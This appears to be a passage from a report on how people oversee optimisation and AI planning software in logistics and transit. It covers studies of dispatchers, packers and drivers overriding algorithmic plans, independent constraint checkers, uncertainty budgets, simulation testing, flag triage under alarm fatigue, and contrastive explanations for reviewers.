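The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. It included only overrides that looked weak when the company compared the profit margins it predicted for the manager's price and the software's price. Blocking these overrides raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides of every kind. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. Overrides that the company expected to do well did increase profits. Blocking the weak ones again appeared to help, but this time the result was not statistically significant.

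Huelden and colleagues, most of whom work for Zalando, suggest that a firm could accept promising overrides and block the rest. This would be riskier in transport, where wrongly blocking an override could wreck a lorry, than in retail, where a bad discount loses some profit. The filter relies on a model, so it can lack the same information as the optimiser. If a dispatcher sends a tall lorry the long way round to avoid a low bridge that is missing from the data, the filter would register only the extra distance and block the override.

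A transport firm could run an experiment on overrides when the dispatcher's plan and the software's plan are both safe and legal. The dispatcher would record her preferred plan, and the software would choose at random which of the two to run. For buses, the firm would have to randomise whole days, since delaying one bus changes the gap in front of the next.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Packers received instructions from an optimiser on which items to put in which box and in what order. They departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

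Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers deviate from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm does not and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't carry out the instruction exactly or doesn't want to. For example, the items may fit into the prescribed box only in one awkward arrangement, so the packer takes a larger one.

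According to a slide summary of Imdahl's study, packing took 50% longer when workers switched boxes. Switching itself may add less time than that, because awkward packages would probably take longer even if the packer kept the original box.

The researchers therefore changed the instructions instead of forbidding the overrides. Their new algorithm predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new or old algorithm. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

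The experiment shows that a plan can save time in practice by using slightly more cardboard than the old optimiser would have allowed. It does not measure whether packers' overrides were good or bad, because packers in both groups could still depart from the instructions.

### Drivers who chose their own order

Delivery drivers can override a route without asking anyone. Li and Phillips, graduate students at MIT, examined a year of deliveries by a soft-drink company, covering 55,525 routes in Mexico and the US. Crews changed the order of stops on 75% of them.

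To estimate the cost of crews' changes to the order of stops, Li and Phillips added up the straight-line distances between stops in the planned order and in the order crews followed. On the routes that crews changed, their order was 2.6% longer on average (12.1% in Mexico and 1.7% in the US). Li and Phillips conclude that the changes added no economic value.

But distance alone can't support that conclusion. If a planned route is already close to the shortest, almost any change will make it longer. A driver who goes an extra kilometre to reach a shop while it is open gets the same score as one who adds a kilometre by taking a wrong turn. An override that accounts for a constraint missing from the optimiser will often look like a mistake when the only measure is the optimiser's own objective.

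In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) used predicted time instead of distance. They took 54,390 courier routes in Shanghai, each with 3 to 19 stops, and trained a model to predict how long each leg would take, including the delivery itself. A solver then found the order of stops with the shortest predicted total time.

The couriers went to the solver's choice of next stop only 47% of the time. Agreement was 65% when they had two packages left and below 30% when they had 14 or more. They tended to prefer the nearest stop, even if this made the rest of the round longer. At the median, a courier's route had a predicted time 54% longer than the solver's. Only about 6% of couriers' routes were at least as quick as the solver's.

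Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found that the routes couriers drove took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted, however much they differed from the solver's. This gives no sign that couriers took these routes to avoid traffic that the model did not know about. If they had, the routes the model predicted to be slowest should have turned out faster than predicted.

The researchers did not know which navigation tools the couriers had, so they can't say that any courier rejected a recommendation. Nobody drove the solver's routes, and the predicted times for those routes are probably too low because of the optimiser's curse.

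*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019) is a smaller study of motorists using navigation apps. Trips on which drivers left the recommended route took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than the app had estimated. With 53 trips and a standard deviation of 12.35 minutes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 6.5 minutes, so the drivers may have lost no time. The app's estimates may also have been too short.

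Amazon has tried to learn from its drivers' departures from planned routes. In a 2021 competition with MIT, teams had to predict the order in which drivers visited their stops. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) explains that the organisers graded each recorded route as high, medium or low quality. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) describes how one team looked for rules that the high-quality routes followed, such as the order in which drivers visited zones, and gave these rules to a conventional solver as constraints.

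This method can recover unwritten rules, but it can also copy bad habits. For example, a solver trained on the Shanghai couriers without any grading would learn to go to the nearest stop.

### Holding buses in Chicago

Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, tested recommendations for holding buses at stops on two busy Chicago routes. Holding means making a bus wait so that the gaps between buses are more even. If passengers arrive without checking a timetable, their average wait is

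(H ÷ 2) × (1 + (σ ÷ H)²),

where H is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. With a bus exactly every ten minutes, the average wait is five minutes. If the gaps alternate between five and fifteen minutes, σ is 5 and the average wait rises to 6.25 minutes, although the same number of buses is running.

One simple rule is to hold a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap in front. A bus that is four minutes behind the bus in front and ten minutes ahead of the one behind would wait three minutes, which makes both gaps seven minutes. The Chicago system included this rule as a fallback. Its main recommendations came from a model trained by trial and error in a simulation whose drivers waited for 50% to 100% of the time they were told to. Separate limits prevented very long holds and late departures.

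Supervisors saw the recommended holding time on a phone or tablet, gave the instruction to the driver in person and recorded it in the app. The first pilot lasted five days in October 2022 on route 81, where driver absences were cancelling 15% to 25% of scheduled trips. A supervisor adjusted departures from the terminal, and some buses had to leave earlier than scheduled. The second lasted two weeks in November 2023 on route 66, where supervisors held buses at stops along the way.

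Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often drivers followed instructions, but not how often supervisors rejected a recommendation. On route 81, 28 of 80 departures (35%) were within 45 seconds of the instructed time. On route 66, they counted 99 of 174 instructions (56.9%) as followed because the bus stayed unusually long at the stop, after allowing for passengers getting on and off. About one in ten buses without an instruction would pass that test too, so the true compliance rate on route 66 may be lower.

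On route 81, drivers were less likely to comply when the instruction was further from the timetable. Those who did not comply tended to leave closer to their scheduled time, although the transit agency had told drivers it would not enforce punctuality during the pilot. Some drivers also believed leaving late would cut into their break. On route 66, some stops were just before traffic lights, which gave drivers a reason to leave early and avoid another red light.

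Drivers who did not comply were more senior on average. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may be more confident in their own way of handling delays. They also warn that supervisors may have given more instructions to junior drivers, whose buses are more likely to run late. These explanations come mainly from the records and earlier research, not from asking the drivers why they refused.

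Passengers waited less during both pilots than in the two weeks before each one.

| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait before | 7.25 minutes | 8.28 minutes | 5.13 minutes |
| Average wait during the pilot | 6.62 minutes | 6.63 minutes | 4.83 minutes |
| Change in wait | −8.7% | −19.9% | −5.8% |
| Change in trips per day | +2.4% | +6.2% | −3.7% |

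The largest improvement, on route 81 in the afternoon, came with the largest increase in trips. Waits also fell on days with similar numbers of trips, so the extra trips don't explain the whole effect. But each pilot also added supervisors dedicated to the route, and the usual afternoon supervisor on route 81 had been less effective than the morning one. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the recommendations from that of having someone there to manage the buses.

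The pilots also did not measure how much the refusals reduced the plans' benefit. Rodriguez and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which buses achieved 88% of the possible benefit when every driver complied half the time, but the benefit fell substantially when certain vehicles never complied. A transit agency may therefore lose little from occasional refusals by many drivers, but more from a few drivers who always refuse.

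### Overrides that protect colleagues

Some operators override a plan even though they know it is the best one by the software's measure. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) is based on interviews with logistics experts who had used an AI planning system at work, some of them since it was introduced several years earlier. The experts trusted the system despite its faults, but they overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. Frequent attempts to improve the system made it harder for them to understand and control.

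Suppose a planner gives a driver a shorter round after three late finishes, and this adds ten kilometres to the fleet's total distance that day. A comparison of distances would count the change as a mistake, but the firm may have saved money if the driver would otherwise have called in sick or resigned. Even if it didn't, its managers may think a rested driver is worth the extra ten kilometres. The interviews show why planners made overrides, but not how much their colleagues benefited or what the overrides cost.

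Some experimental evidence suggests that giving workers a choice need not reduce output. An article from INFORMS (2025), the professional society for operations research, describes a field experiment in which warehouse order pickers could choose their own tasks. Having the choice improved their satisfaction and motivation without reducing their productivity.

A firm that wants to account for well-being can add a constraint, such as a limit on consecutive late finishes, so that planners do not have to override the plan each time. Planners would still need to override it for problems that drivers tell them about in confidence.

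### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Operators may also override a good plan because an earlier one was bad, a response known as algorithm aversion. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul trace the idea to a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2018, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly.

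Calling the software AI may make the reaction stronger. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) compared managers' responses to AI forecasts and to forecasts from traditional models that performed identically. When performance was poor, managers made larger adjustments to the AI forecasts.

Automation bias leads to the opposite mistake, accepting a bad recommendation. In thesis experiments, Zhang found that people were especially likely to rely too much on AI when a decision was difficult and after they had used the system repeatedly.

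The same person can accept bad proposals and override good ones. The bakery's dispatcher might approve early visits to café D for weeks because the software proposes them. After a driver finds the door locked, she might start moving every early delivery later, including those to cafés that open at six. A manager who responded to the first mistake by telling her to trust the software less would make the second one worse.

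### When overriding pays

In 2024, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better where people alone outperformed the AI, which fits the car-parts buyers' success with new products. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and cover many kinds of task, so their average is a poor guide to a particular dispatch desk today. The more recent studies in Shanghai and Chicago followed people at their usual jobs, but neither blocked overrides at random to measure their effect.

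A firm can estimate the value of its own overrides from the share of plans that are bad, how often operators override good and bad plans, and how much each override gains or loses. Suppose 5% of plans are bad. Operators override 60% of these and gain $1,000 each time. They also override 10% of the good plans and lose $100 each time. The average gain per plan is

0.05 × 0.60 × $1,000 − 0.95 × 0.10 × $100 = $30 − $9.50 = $20.50.

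Operators' overrides improve 30 of every 1,000 plans and make 95 worse, so 76% of the overrides do harm. Review is still worthwhile because a bad plan costs ten times as much as an unnecessary override.

If correcting a bad plan gains only $200, the same operators lose the firm $3.50 per plan. The break-even gain is $9.50 ÷ 0.03, or about $317. If the gain stays at $1,000 but the optimiser improves, overrides lose the firm money once fewer than about 1.6% of plans are bad.

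The table compares these results with two other operators. One is more sceptical, and the other overrides plans at random.

| Case | Bad plans overridden | Good plans overridden | Gain from correcting a bad plan | Average result per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 10% | $1,000 | +$20.50 |
| Smaller gain | 60% | 10% | $200 | −$3.50 |
| More sceptical operator | 70% | 25% | $1,000 | +$11.25 |
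| Random overrides | 12.5% | 12.5% | $1,000 | −$5.63 |

The sceptical operator catches more bad plans but also spoils more good ones, so she is worth less to the firm. The operator who overrides at random changes 12.5% of all plans, the same share as the operator in the original example, so a manager could not tell them apart by override rate alone.

These figures don't include the reviewer's time. If a dispatcher costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each plan, review costs $5 per plan and the gain falls to $15.50. At 41 minutes per plan, the gain falls to zero.

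## How can brittle or high-risk plans be flagged before they take effect?

Review is worthwhile only if it is quick, so a firm needs a fast way to find the plans that need a person's attention. Software can do much of this before anyone opens the plan. The quickest checks take seconds and catch obvious errors. Sending drivers round the routes is the most expensive check, but it can reveal problems that are not recorded in any database. It makes sense to run the quick checks first, to avoid simulating a route for a van that cannot hold its load.

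### Checking the inputs and the rules

The first check is on the data, before the optimiser runs. A short program can flag a customer with no opening hours, a driving time that implies 200 kilometres an hour, or a loading time entered with a question mark, as in Louisville. It will miss a wrong number that looks reasonable, such as a driving time between cafés A and C that doesn't yet include the roadworks.

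Some wrong inputs become obvious only once there is a draft plan. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, gave eleven language models 31 planning jobs from paid consulting projects in ten industries. The models could question a simulated client at any time, but they asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Depending on the model, 11% to 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix. One model also asked questions when it had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, and 71% of those led to a fix. Late questions have an advantage in this comparison because they usually concern a definite fault. Still, a planner who finds something odd in a draft should ask the depot about it.

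The next check uses a separate program to read the finished plan and test every constraint. *R-ConstraintBench* (2025) describes one for project schedules. It checks that no task starts before the tasks it depends on have finished, that the work never needs more resources than are available, and that nothing runs during planned downtime. It also checks start times and forbidden overlaps, and labels each violation by type. A bus company could use the same tests to find a driver who is due to start a second trip before finishing the first.

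This program should share no code with the optimiser, or one mistake could affect both. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) reports schedules produced by programs that AI agents had written. The researchers used checkers separate from the agents' own and tested them on deliberately corrupted schedules, all of which the checkers rejected. The bakery could test its checker the same way, with a plan that deliberately puts twelve crates in a van. It should also try some good plans, since a checker that rejected everything would pass the first test.

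Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a checker is worth having. They tested the models' plans with checkers that the models could not see. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of submissions obeyed every rule in every test case. Those that passed averaged 97% to 101% of the score of the plans human experts had sold to the same clients. The models therefore differed much more in how often their plans were valid than in how efficient the valid plans were.

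A constraint checker cannot test a rule that nobody has written down, and it will pass a plan that satisfies every written rule but optimises for the wrong objective. Grok 4.6 was the model whose plans passed most often, and 69% of its recorded errors were mistakes about the objective or about uncertain information.

Published evidence of independent checkers in routine use is scarce. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, classified 101 studies of schedulers that use machine learning. They found no direct evidence of an independent check on the final schedule in the examples they examined most closely, but they did not choose those examples to measure how common such checks are. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) treats connecting language models to constraint checkers as future work.

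Software can block a plan that breaks a firm rule instead of asking a busy dispatcher to judge it, but staff then need another plan before the commit point. Zieger and Richta suggest, as an example target for DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant, that at least 90% of runs in peak traffic should pass its 10% test. If a run fails, German dispatchers can keep the existing train order, but a depot waiting to load its vans has no plan to fall back on unless it has kept the previous day's routes.

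### Comparing with the last plan and setting limits

A program can also compare the new plan with the last one that worked and list the largest differences, such as a customer visited two hours earlier or a school that has lost half its buses. If last week's van reached café D after nine, the comparison would show this week's early visit even if nobody had entered the café's opening hours.

The comparison misses any fault that both plans share. It also flags many harmless changes after a major redesign. Louisville changed its routes, start times and school choice system together, so almost every line would have differed. Even there, a count of stops by school would have helped settle whether the routes left out two schools, which the auditors and AlphaRoute still dispute.

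A firm can also score the old plan on the new day's orders and compare it with the new plan. Suppose the old routes would take 1,010 minutes and the new ones 1,000, but the new plan gives 30 of 40 drivers an unfamiliar round. The estimated driving times are probably not accurate enough for a ten-minute difference to be meaningful, so the firm might keep the old routes.

Limits on individual values are nearly as easy to check. The software can flag a break of less than five minutes between bus runs, a child's ride of more than an hour, or a driver's working day of more than ten hours. Louisville's planners never received the figures for drivers' working days or long rides, although a computer could have calculated them from the routes in moments.

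These limits do not show how small delays combine. In the earlier example of a bus making three runs, five minutes of slack after each run would satisfy a five-minute limit, but the third run would still start late 20% of the time. Also, if the optimiser treats the limit as a constraint, such as keeping rides under 60 minutes, it may return dozens of 59-minute rides, because staying well below the limit does not improve the plan's score. The software should therefore also report how many values are close to the limit.

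### An uncertainty budget for a fixed route

*The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, introduced a way to account for several delays at once. The planner chooses a number, Γ (gamma), called the uncertainty budget, and protects the plan against any Γ of the uncertain values going wrong together. Protecting it against every possible delay on the same day would usually be too expensive.

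Bertsimas and Sim built this protection into the optimiser's constraints, but the same calculation can test a plan that already exists. For a route, let d(j) be the most that leg j can run late, and let s be the slack. The route passes if

max Σ d(j) ≤ s, where the sum covers the legs in a set S, and the maximum is over every set S of at most Γ legs.

When Γ is a whole number, this means adding up the Γ largest delays and comparing the total with the slack. Suppose a route has 12 minutes of slack and six legs, which can run late by 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 minutes.

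| Γ | Worst total delay | Is 12 minutes of slack enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 minutes | Yes |
| 2 | 8 + 7 = 15 minutes | No |
| 3 | 8 + 7 + 5 = 20 minutes | No |
| 6 | 29 minutes | No |

The route can absorb any one delay but not the worst two together. The budget Γ can also be a fraction. At 1.5, the worst leg is fully late and the next worst is late by half its maximum, which gives 8 + 3.5 = 11.5 minutes, so the route passes. The largest budget it can absorb is 1 + 4/7, or about 1.57. A dispatcher with forty routes could sort them by this limit and check the lowest first.

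The limit does not measure how likely the route is to fail, since it is 1.57 in all three cases below. Of the 15 possible pairs of late legs, only two have delays that add up to more than the 12 minutes of slack. If each leg independently has a 10% chance of running late by its full amount, the delays exceed the slack on about 2.5% of days. If the chance is 20%, they exceed it on about 11% of days. If a storm delays all six legs together on one day in ten, the route fails on 10% of days, although each leg is late no more often than in the first case.

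Bertsimas and Sim give an approximate rule for choosing Γ from an acceptable chance of failure, but it works poorly on short routes. For six legs and a 1% chance of failure, the rule gives a Γ of about 6.7, which is more than the number of legs.

The test also assumes that all the slack is still available when a delay happens. If six of the 12 minutes are a scheduled wait after the third leg, they cannot absorb a delay on the fourth. The planner would then have to repeat the test for each part of the route.

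Hu (2026), in *Post-Solve Robustness in Decision Engines*, proposes that optimisers attach a short report to every plan. The report would give the amount of change the plan can certainly withstand, its estimated chance of failing, the smallest change that would break it, and one to three fallback plans. For the bakery's 76-minute plan, the smallest breaking change is one extra crate for café A or C, and the fallback is the 81-minute plan. Hu would also limit the time spent on the report, because it is useless after the plan has taken effect. No experiment or deployment supports the proposal.

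Another method searches for a plan's weak points and then changes the plan. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, a 2026 tutorial on humanitarian logistics, uses two models in turn. One plans the deliveries, and the other finds road links that many vehicles depend on and penalises their use. The first model then chooses a detour if the penalty exceeds the cost of the longer road. This kind of search can find a dangerous combination that nobody thought to test. Hu warns that it can take a lot of computing, and the combination it finds may be too unlikely to matter.

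### Simulating the plan

A simulation runs the plan many times with different delays and counts how often the plan fails. It can trace how a late bus affects its next run, its driver's next duty and passengers' connections, which the uncertainty budget for a single route cannot do.

*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) applies a test of this kind to staffing schedules for the human porters that robots might assist. The researchers used recorded transport requests to simulate 168 schedules, running each one 30 times over a 30-day period. To pass, a schedule could leave no more than 10% of all requests, and 5% of urgent ones, late or incomplete. The test also limited unfinished requests and how busy the porters could be.

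Only ten schedules passed. The cheapest used 112 staff hours a day and kept porters busy only about half the time, so it needed a lot of slack. This result comes from a simulation, and the schedule may perform differently in the hospital.

A firm also needs enough simulation runs to detect rare failures. If a plan survives 30 independent simulated days, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, using a 95% confidence limit. It would have to survive about 300 such days to lower that limit to 1%. Running them may take only minutes, but extra runs cannot correct a faulty simulation.

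*GROSS* (2026), which presents an open simulation of the German rail network, describes one fault in rail simulations. Many tools for building these simulations were designed for roads. If they convert railway junctions carelessly, simulated trains can block each other in ways real trains would not. A planner might then waste days fixing a sound timetable. To guard against this, a firm can first simulate last month's timetable and check whether the simulated delays match the real ones.

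### Britain's East Coast timetable

On 14 December 2025, a new timetable began on Britain's East Coast Main Line, with more and faster trains between London and the north of England and Scotland. A task force of train operators, funders and other bodies had worked out much of it, so it was not simply an optimiser's output, but a simulation tests a timetable the same way whoever wrote it.

In January 2024, the project board for the new East Coast Main Line timetable agreed to launch it that December. An industry assurance office then recommended a delay because the operators' plans and their existing rights to use the track still conflicted. *The East Coast Mainline timetable change* (Burrows, 2025), a letter to the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes these events and gives the results of simulations of the timetable. In the simulations, running more than 100 extra trains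 a day in Network Rail's Eastern region lowered the share of trains on time by 1.2 percentage points in the year to March 2026, and eventually by 2.3 points.

Burrows manages that region for Network Rail and was asking for a lower punctuality target, so she had an interest in a pessimistic forecast. However, ORR agreed in January 2026 that punctuality would probably fall. Haigh (2025) reports in *all change for east coast services* that Network Rail's analysis predicted a fall of nearly 9% for LNER, the main long-distance operator. After ORR published the analysis, LNER dropped six promised services from the launch and said it hoped to restore them from spring 2026.

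The timetable went ahead despite the warning. The task force knew the forecast but recommended proceeding because it valued the extra capacity more than the lost punctuality. Freight operators, ScotRail and Transport Scotland had raised concerns. The government, also aware of the forecast, accepted the recommendation. Burrows puts the benefit to funders at £60 million a year in revenue.

The forecast also depended on what staff would do on the platforms. *Delivering the East Coast 2025 Timetable* (Knapton, 2026), a summary of a talk by the joint head of performance for LNER and Network Rail, reports that the timetable works only if trains stop at stations for no more than 90 seconds. The companies therefore taught staff and passengers why prompt departures matter. A train that stopped for 30 seconds too long at each of six stations would be three minutes late from those stops alone.

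ORR's *Annual assessment of Network Rail 2025 to 2026* calls the timetable change "well prepared for and executed". Over the year, the share of Eastern trains arriving within three minutes of schedule fell from 85.0% to 84.5%. This fall does not confirm the forecast, because the forecast used a stricter measure of punctuality and the new timetable ran for less than four months of that year. Network Rail's *Eastern CP7 Delivery Plan Year 3 update* (2026) also calls the launch a success, but says performance since the original plan has not consistently met the standard users expect.

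### Trial runs by drivers

A driver on a trial run can find a corner that is too tight for the bus or a stop with nowhere to pull in. Louisville's drivers practised their routes during the week when schools were closed, but the first day had already gone wrong.

Trial runs can miss problems too. A practice run with an empty bus would not have shown whether each child needed five seconds or ten to board, and a run in August misses term-time traffic. For a district with 550 buses, a three-hour trial of every morning route would take 1,650 hours of drivers' time. It would take less time to test only the routes that earlier checks have flagged, plus a few chosen at random in case those checks have missed something.

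Planners can also introduce a plan in stages. Liu, Lin and colleagues describe how the electronics manufacturer Seagate did this with a factory scheduling system. Seagate began with local trials, and staff could adjust how strongly the system guided the work. It used automatic validation and monitoring by operators before giving the system wider control, and the system has run continuously since June 2022. A bus company could start with one depot, provided the new routes do not depend on changes at other depots.

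### Which flags come first

These checks can produce dozens of flags for one morning's plan, and the dispatcher may not reach them all before the commit point. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The simplest way to rank flags on that basis is to multiply each one's likelihood of harm by its severity.

Suppose a dispatcher has two flags to review. One is for a 50% chance of missing a delivery window, which carries a $4,000 penalty, so the expected loss is $2,000. The other is for a bridge on a lorry's route whose height nobody has confirmed, with a one in 1,000 chance of a crash. If the firm ranks flags by expected cost, the bridge comes first only if a crash costs more than $2 million ($2,000 ÷ 0.001). With a lower figure, the dispatcher would deal with the delivery window first and might never reach the bridge.

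To prevent this, the firm can put possible injuries in a separate group at the top of the list, and multiply likelihood by harm only to rank flags within each group. The bridge then comes first whatever the penalty. The group needs a minimum level of risk, set above that of an ordinary drive, because every journey carries some chance of a crash and the software would otherwise put every route at the top.

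Network Rail assesses safety separately from punctuality. According to Burrows, the East Coast timetable went through a safety validation to check whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable. The validation identified no significant safety risks, although the simulations predicted more late trains.

Any ranking also depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the software gives 100 flagged deliveries each a 20% chance of being late, about 20 of them should be late when the plan goes ahead unchanged. If only five are, the software is overestimating the risk, and reviewers are spending time on these flags that they could spend on others.

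### How many flags a dispatcher can check

Suppose a dispatcher can check 240 assignments in an eight-hour shift, at two minutes each. The system makes 2,000 assignments, of which 40 are bad. Checking them all would take more than eight dispatchers. A detector flags 90% of the bad assignments and, wrongly, 10% of the good ones:

0.90 × 40 + 0.10 × 1,960 = 36 + 196 = 232 flags.

The dispatcher has just enough time to review these. But suppose she approves 40% of the bad assignments she examines, an illustrative rate based on the four pilots in ten who accepted the poor route over Texas. She then stops about 22 of the 36 bad assignments that were flagged and approves the other 14. The detector missed four more, so about 18 of the 40 bad assignments take effect.

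The table compares this detector with two others and with checking 240 assignments at random. The comparison assumes that the dispatcher always approves 40% of the bad assignments she checks, and that when there are too many flags, she checks a random 240 of them.

| Bad assignments flagged | Good assignments flagged | Total flags | Time to check all flags | Bad assignments that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
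| No detector | No detector | – | – | About 37 |
| 80% | 5% | 130 | 4 hours 20 minutes | About 21 |
| 90% | 10% | 232 | 7 hours 44 minutes | About 18 |
| 95% | 20% | 430 | 14 hours 20 minutes | About 27 |

The detector that finds 95% of bad assignments gives a worse result than the one that finds 80%, because it raises more flags than the dispatcher can review. The 80% detector also leaves her nearly four minutes for each flag. If the extra time reduced the share of flagged bad assignments she approves from 40% to 30%, just under 18 bad assignments would take effect, slightly fewer than with the 90% detector.

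In the original example, only 36 of the 232 flags are real, so more than five in six are false alarms. After weeks of this, the dispatcher may start to dismiss flags without looking properly, which is known as alarm fatigue. If she approved 70% of the flagged bad assignments, about 29 of the 40 bad assignments would take effect, including the four that were never flagged.

Improving the optimiser can make alarm fatigue worse. If only ten of the 2,000 assignments are bad, the same detector raises nine real flags and 199 false ones, so the dispatcher finds a real fault only once in every 23 flags.

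The firm can cut false alarms by removing checks that rarely find a real problem, unless they guard against serious injury. It can also group flags with the same cause, so that if one wrong loading time affects 60 routes, the dispatcher gets one message about the loading time instead of 60 warnings about late buses.

### Failures that no test contains

Every check depends on what its designers thought to include. A simulation based on two years of delays will not contain a road closure unlike any in those years. It may also leave out the people who have to keep the plan up to date. A simulation of Southwest's flights in a winter storm would have missed the main problem if it assumed that crew records were always current. To find that weakness, the airline would have had to include how many changes its schedulers could process in an hour.

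A firm can prepare for unfamiliar events by testing their effects without specifying a cause. It can ask what would happen if it lost a depot, a quarter of its drivers or its telephone system for two hours. The uncertainty budget also doesn't depend on why two legs run late, but it does depend on the maximum delay listed for each leg. If the leg whose maximum delay is listed as eight minutes can run 30 minutes late, that delay alone would break the route that passed with Γ = 1.

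A firm can also have people check some of the assignments that the detector did not flag. In the example, the dispatcher has time to check eight of these a shift. Only four of the 1,768 unflagged assignments are bad, so on most days she will find nothing. Over 250 shifts she would check 2,000 and see four or five bad ones. If she recognises 60% of them, she will find about three faults a year that the detector missed, and the firm can add a check for each. Complaints from drivers and customers will reveal others, but only after the plan has taken effect.

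## What does a reviewer need to see to challenge a plan?

A flag shows a dispatcher where to look, but to challenge the plan she also has to understand what it would do and what she would give up by choosing differently. A full account of how the software works is a poor way to give her that understanding. Cegarra and Hoc (2008), in *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*, examined how people reschedule factory work after a machine produces the first schedule. They distinguish an understandable result, which follows the conventions schedulers expect, from an understandable algorithm, whose workings and constraints schedulers can follow.

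Understandable results were necessary for good production performance and for limiting complacency. Making the algorithm itself understandable led to poor performance, because working out what it had done took too much effort.

The bakery's dispatcher would have the same difficulty with a record of every swap the solver tried, which would take her all morning to read and would not show that café D is closed at half past seven. If her screen lists each van's stops in order, with times, she can quickly see that a van will reach D then.

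Even a short reason takes time to read. In the University of Nottingham's *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, 90 people solved traffic-route problems using AI recommendations, and only some of them received reasons for the recommendations. Giving reasons reduced the recommendations' potential to relieve people's workload.

Explanations can also change how much people use advice without improving the advice. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice from algorithms that differed in transparency and complexity. They concluded that the effect of transparency on how much people use advice depends on how complex the algorithm is. So if dispatchers accept more recommendations after a vendor adds explanations, they are not necessarily accepting the right ones.

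### Watching the solver or changing its plan

Liu and colleagues tested a simple way to let people see a solver at work. They showed 28 people plans for sending electricians to customers. Half of the participants knew something about optimisation or vehicle routing. One solver produced near-optimal plans, and the other's plans were 30% worse. For half the solvers they rated, participants also watched an animation of the plans improving, with a line chart of the falling distance.

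Without the animation, five of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one. With it, 13 did, including six of the 14 experts. Participants also felt they understood the strategy better with the animation, whichever solver they were watching.

The line on the chart could only fall, because the solver recorded a plan only if it beat the previous one. In early tests, people had judged solvers by how steeply the line fell, so the researchers adjusted the charts to give every line a similar slope. One participant still said that the falling line "convinces me that the solver is doing its work properly".

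The second experiment let people test the plans. Liu and colleagues recruited 30 people and added a medium solver, whose plans were 15% worse than the good solver's. Ten could only look at the plans. Another ten could drag customers to a different electrician or a different place in the order and immediately see the new distance. The last ten could also press a button that found the best order for one electrician's stops.

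Five of the ten participants who could only look trusted the medium solver more than the good one, while none of the ten who had the button did. On Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time, although this is one of many comparisons in the study.

People with the button learned by trying to beat the solver. They found shorter routes for about five of the poor solver's six plans and three of the medium solver's, but only one person improved on any of the good solver's plans. Their improvements to the poor solver's plans averaged 10.5%. If a good plan is 100 km long and a poor one is 130 km, an improvement of that size shortens the poor one to about 116 km, so people could show that a plan was bad without coming close to the best one.

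Most participants were in their twenties, many were students or researchers, and no problem had more than about 15 customers. Editing a plan also tests it only against the written objective. If the bakery's dispatcher moves café D's delivery to after nine, the screen may show that the route is longer but not that the van no longer arrives when the door is locked.

### "Why not van 2?"

Trying changes by hand is slow when one move forces several others. With a contrastive explanation, the solver works out these changes and compares the plan with the one the operator had in mind. For example, a dispatcher might ask why van 1 is due to deliver to a garden centre when van 2 drives past the gate.

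1. She asks, "Why doesn't van 2 serve the garden centre?"
2. The system turns her question into a constraint. In the notation used for the bakery, it sets y(garden centre, van 2) to 1.
3. The solver runs again with this constraint. It may exceed the legal limit on drivers' hours, but only by as little as possible, and among those plans it looks for the shortest.
4. The system compares the two plans. The original covers 480 km and keeps every driver within the limit. The new one covers 492 km, and van 2's driver works 25 minutes too long.

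The dispatcher can now dispute something specific. The model may allow 45 minutes for unloading at the garden centre when she knows that a new forklift has cut this to 15. With the shorter time, the driver would finish five minutes inside the limit. She can ask the planner to correct the unloading time, then decide whether using van 2 is worth 12 km.

Step 3 matters because the system could easily solve a different problem. If the solver treated the legal limit as absolute, it would report only that no plan exists, and she would not learn that the driver was 25 minutes over. If it ignored the limit and minimised distance alone, it might return the 492 km plan even though a 505 km plan would keep every driver within the limit, and she would then drop a workable idea.

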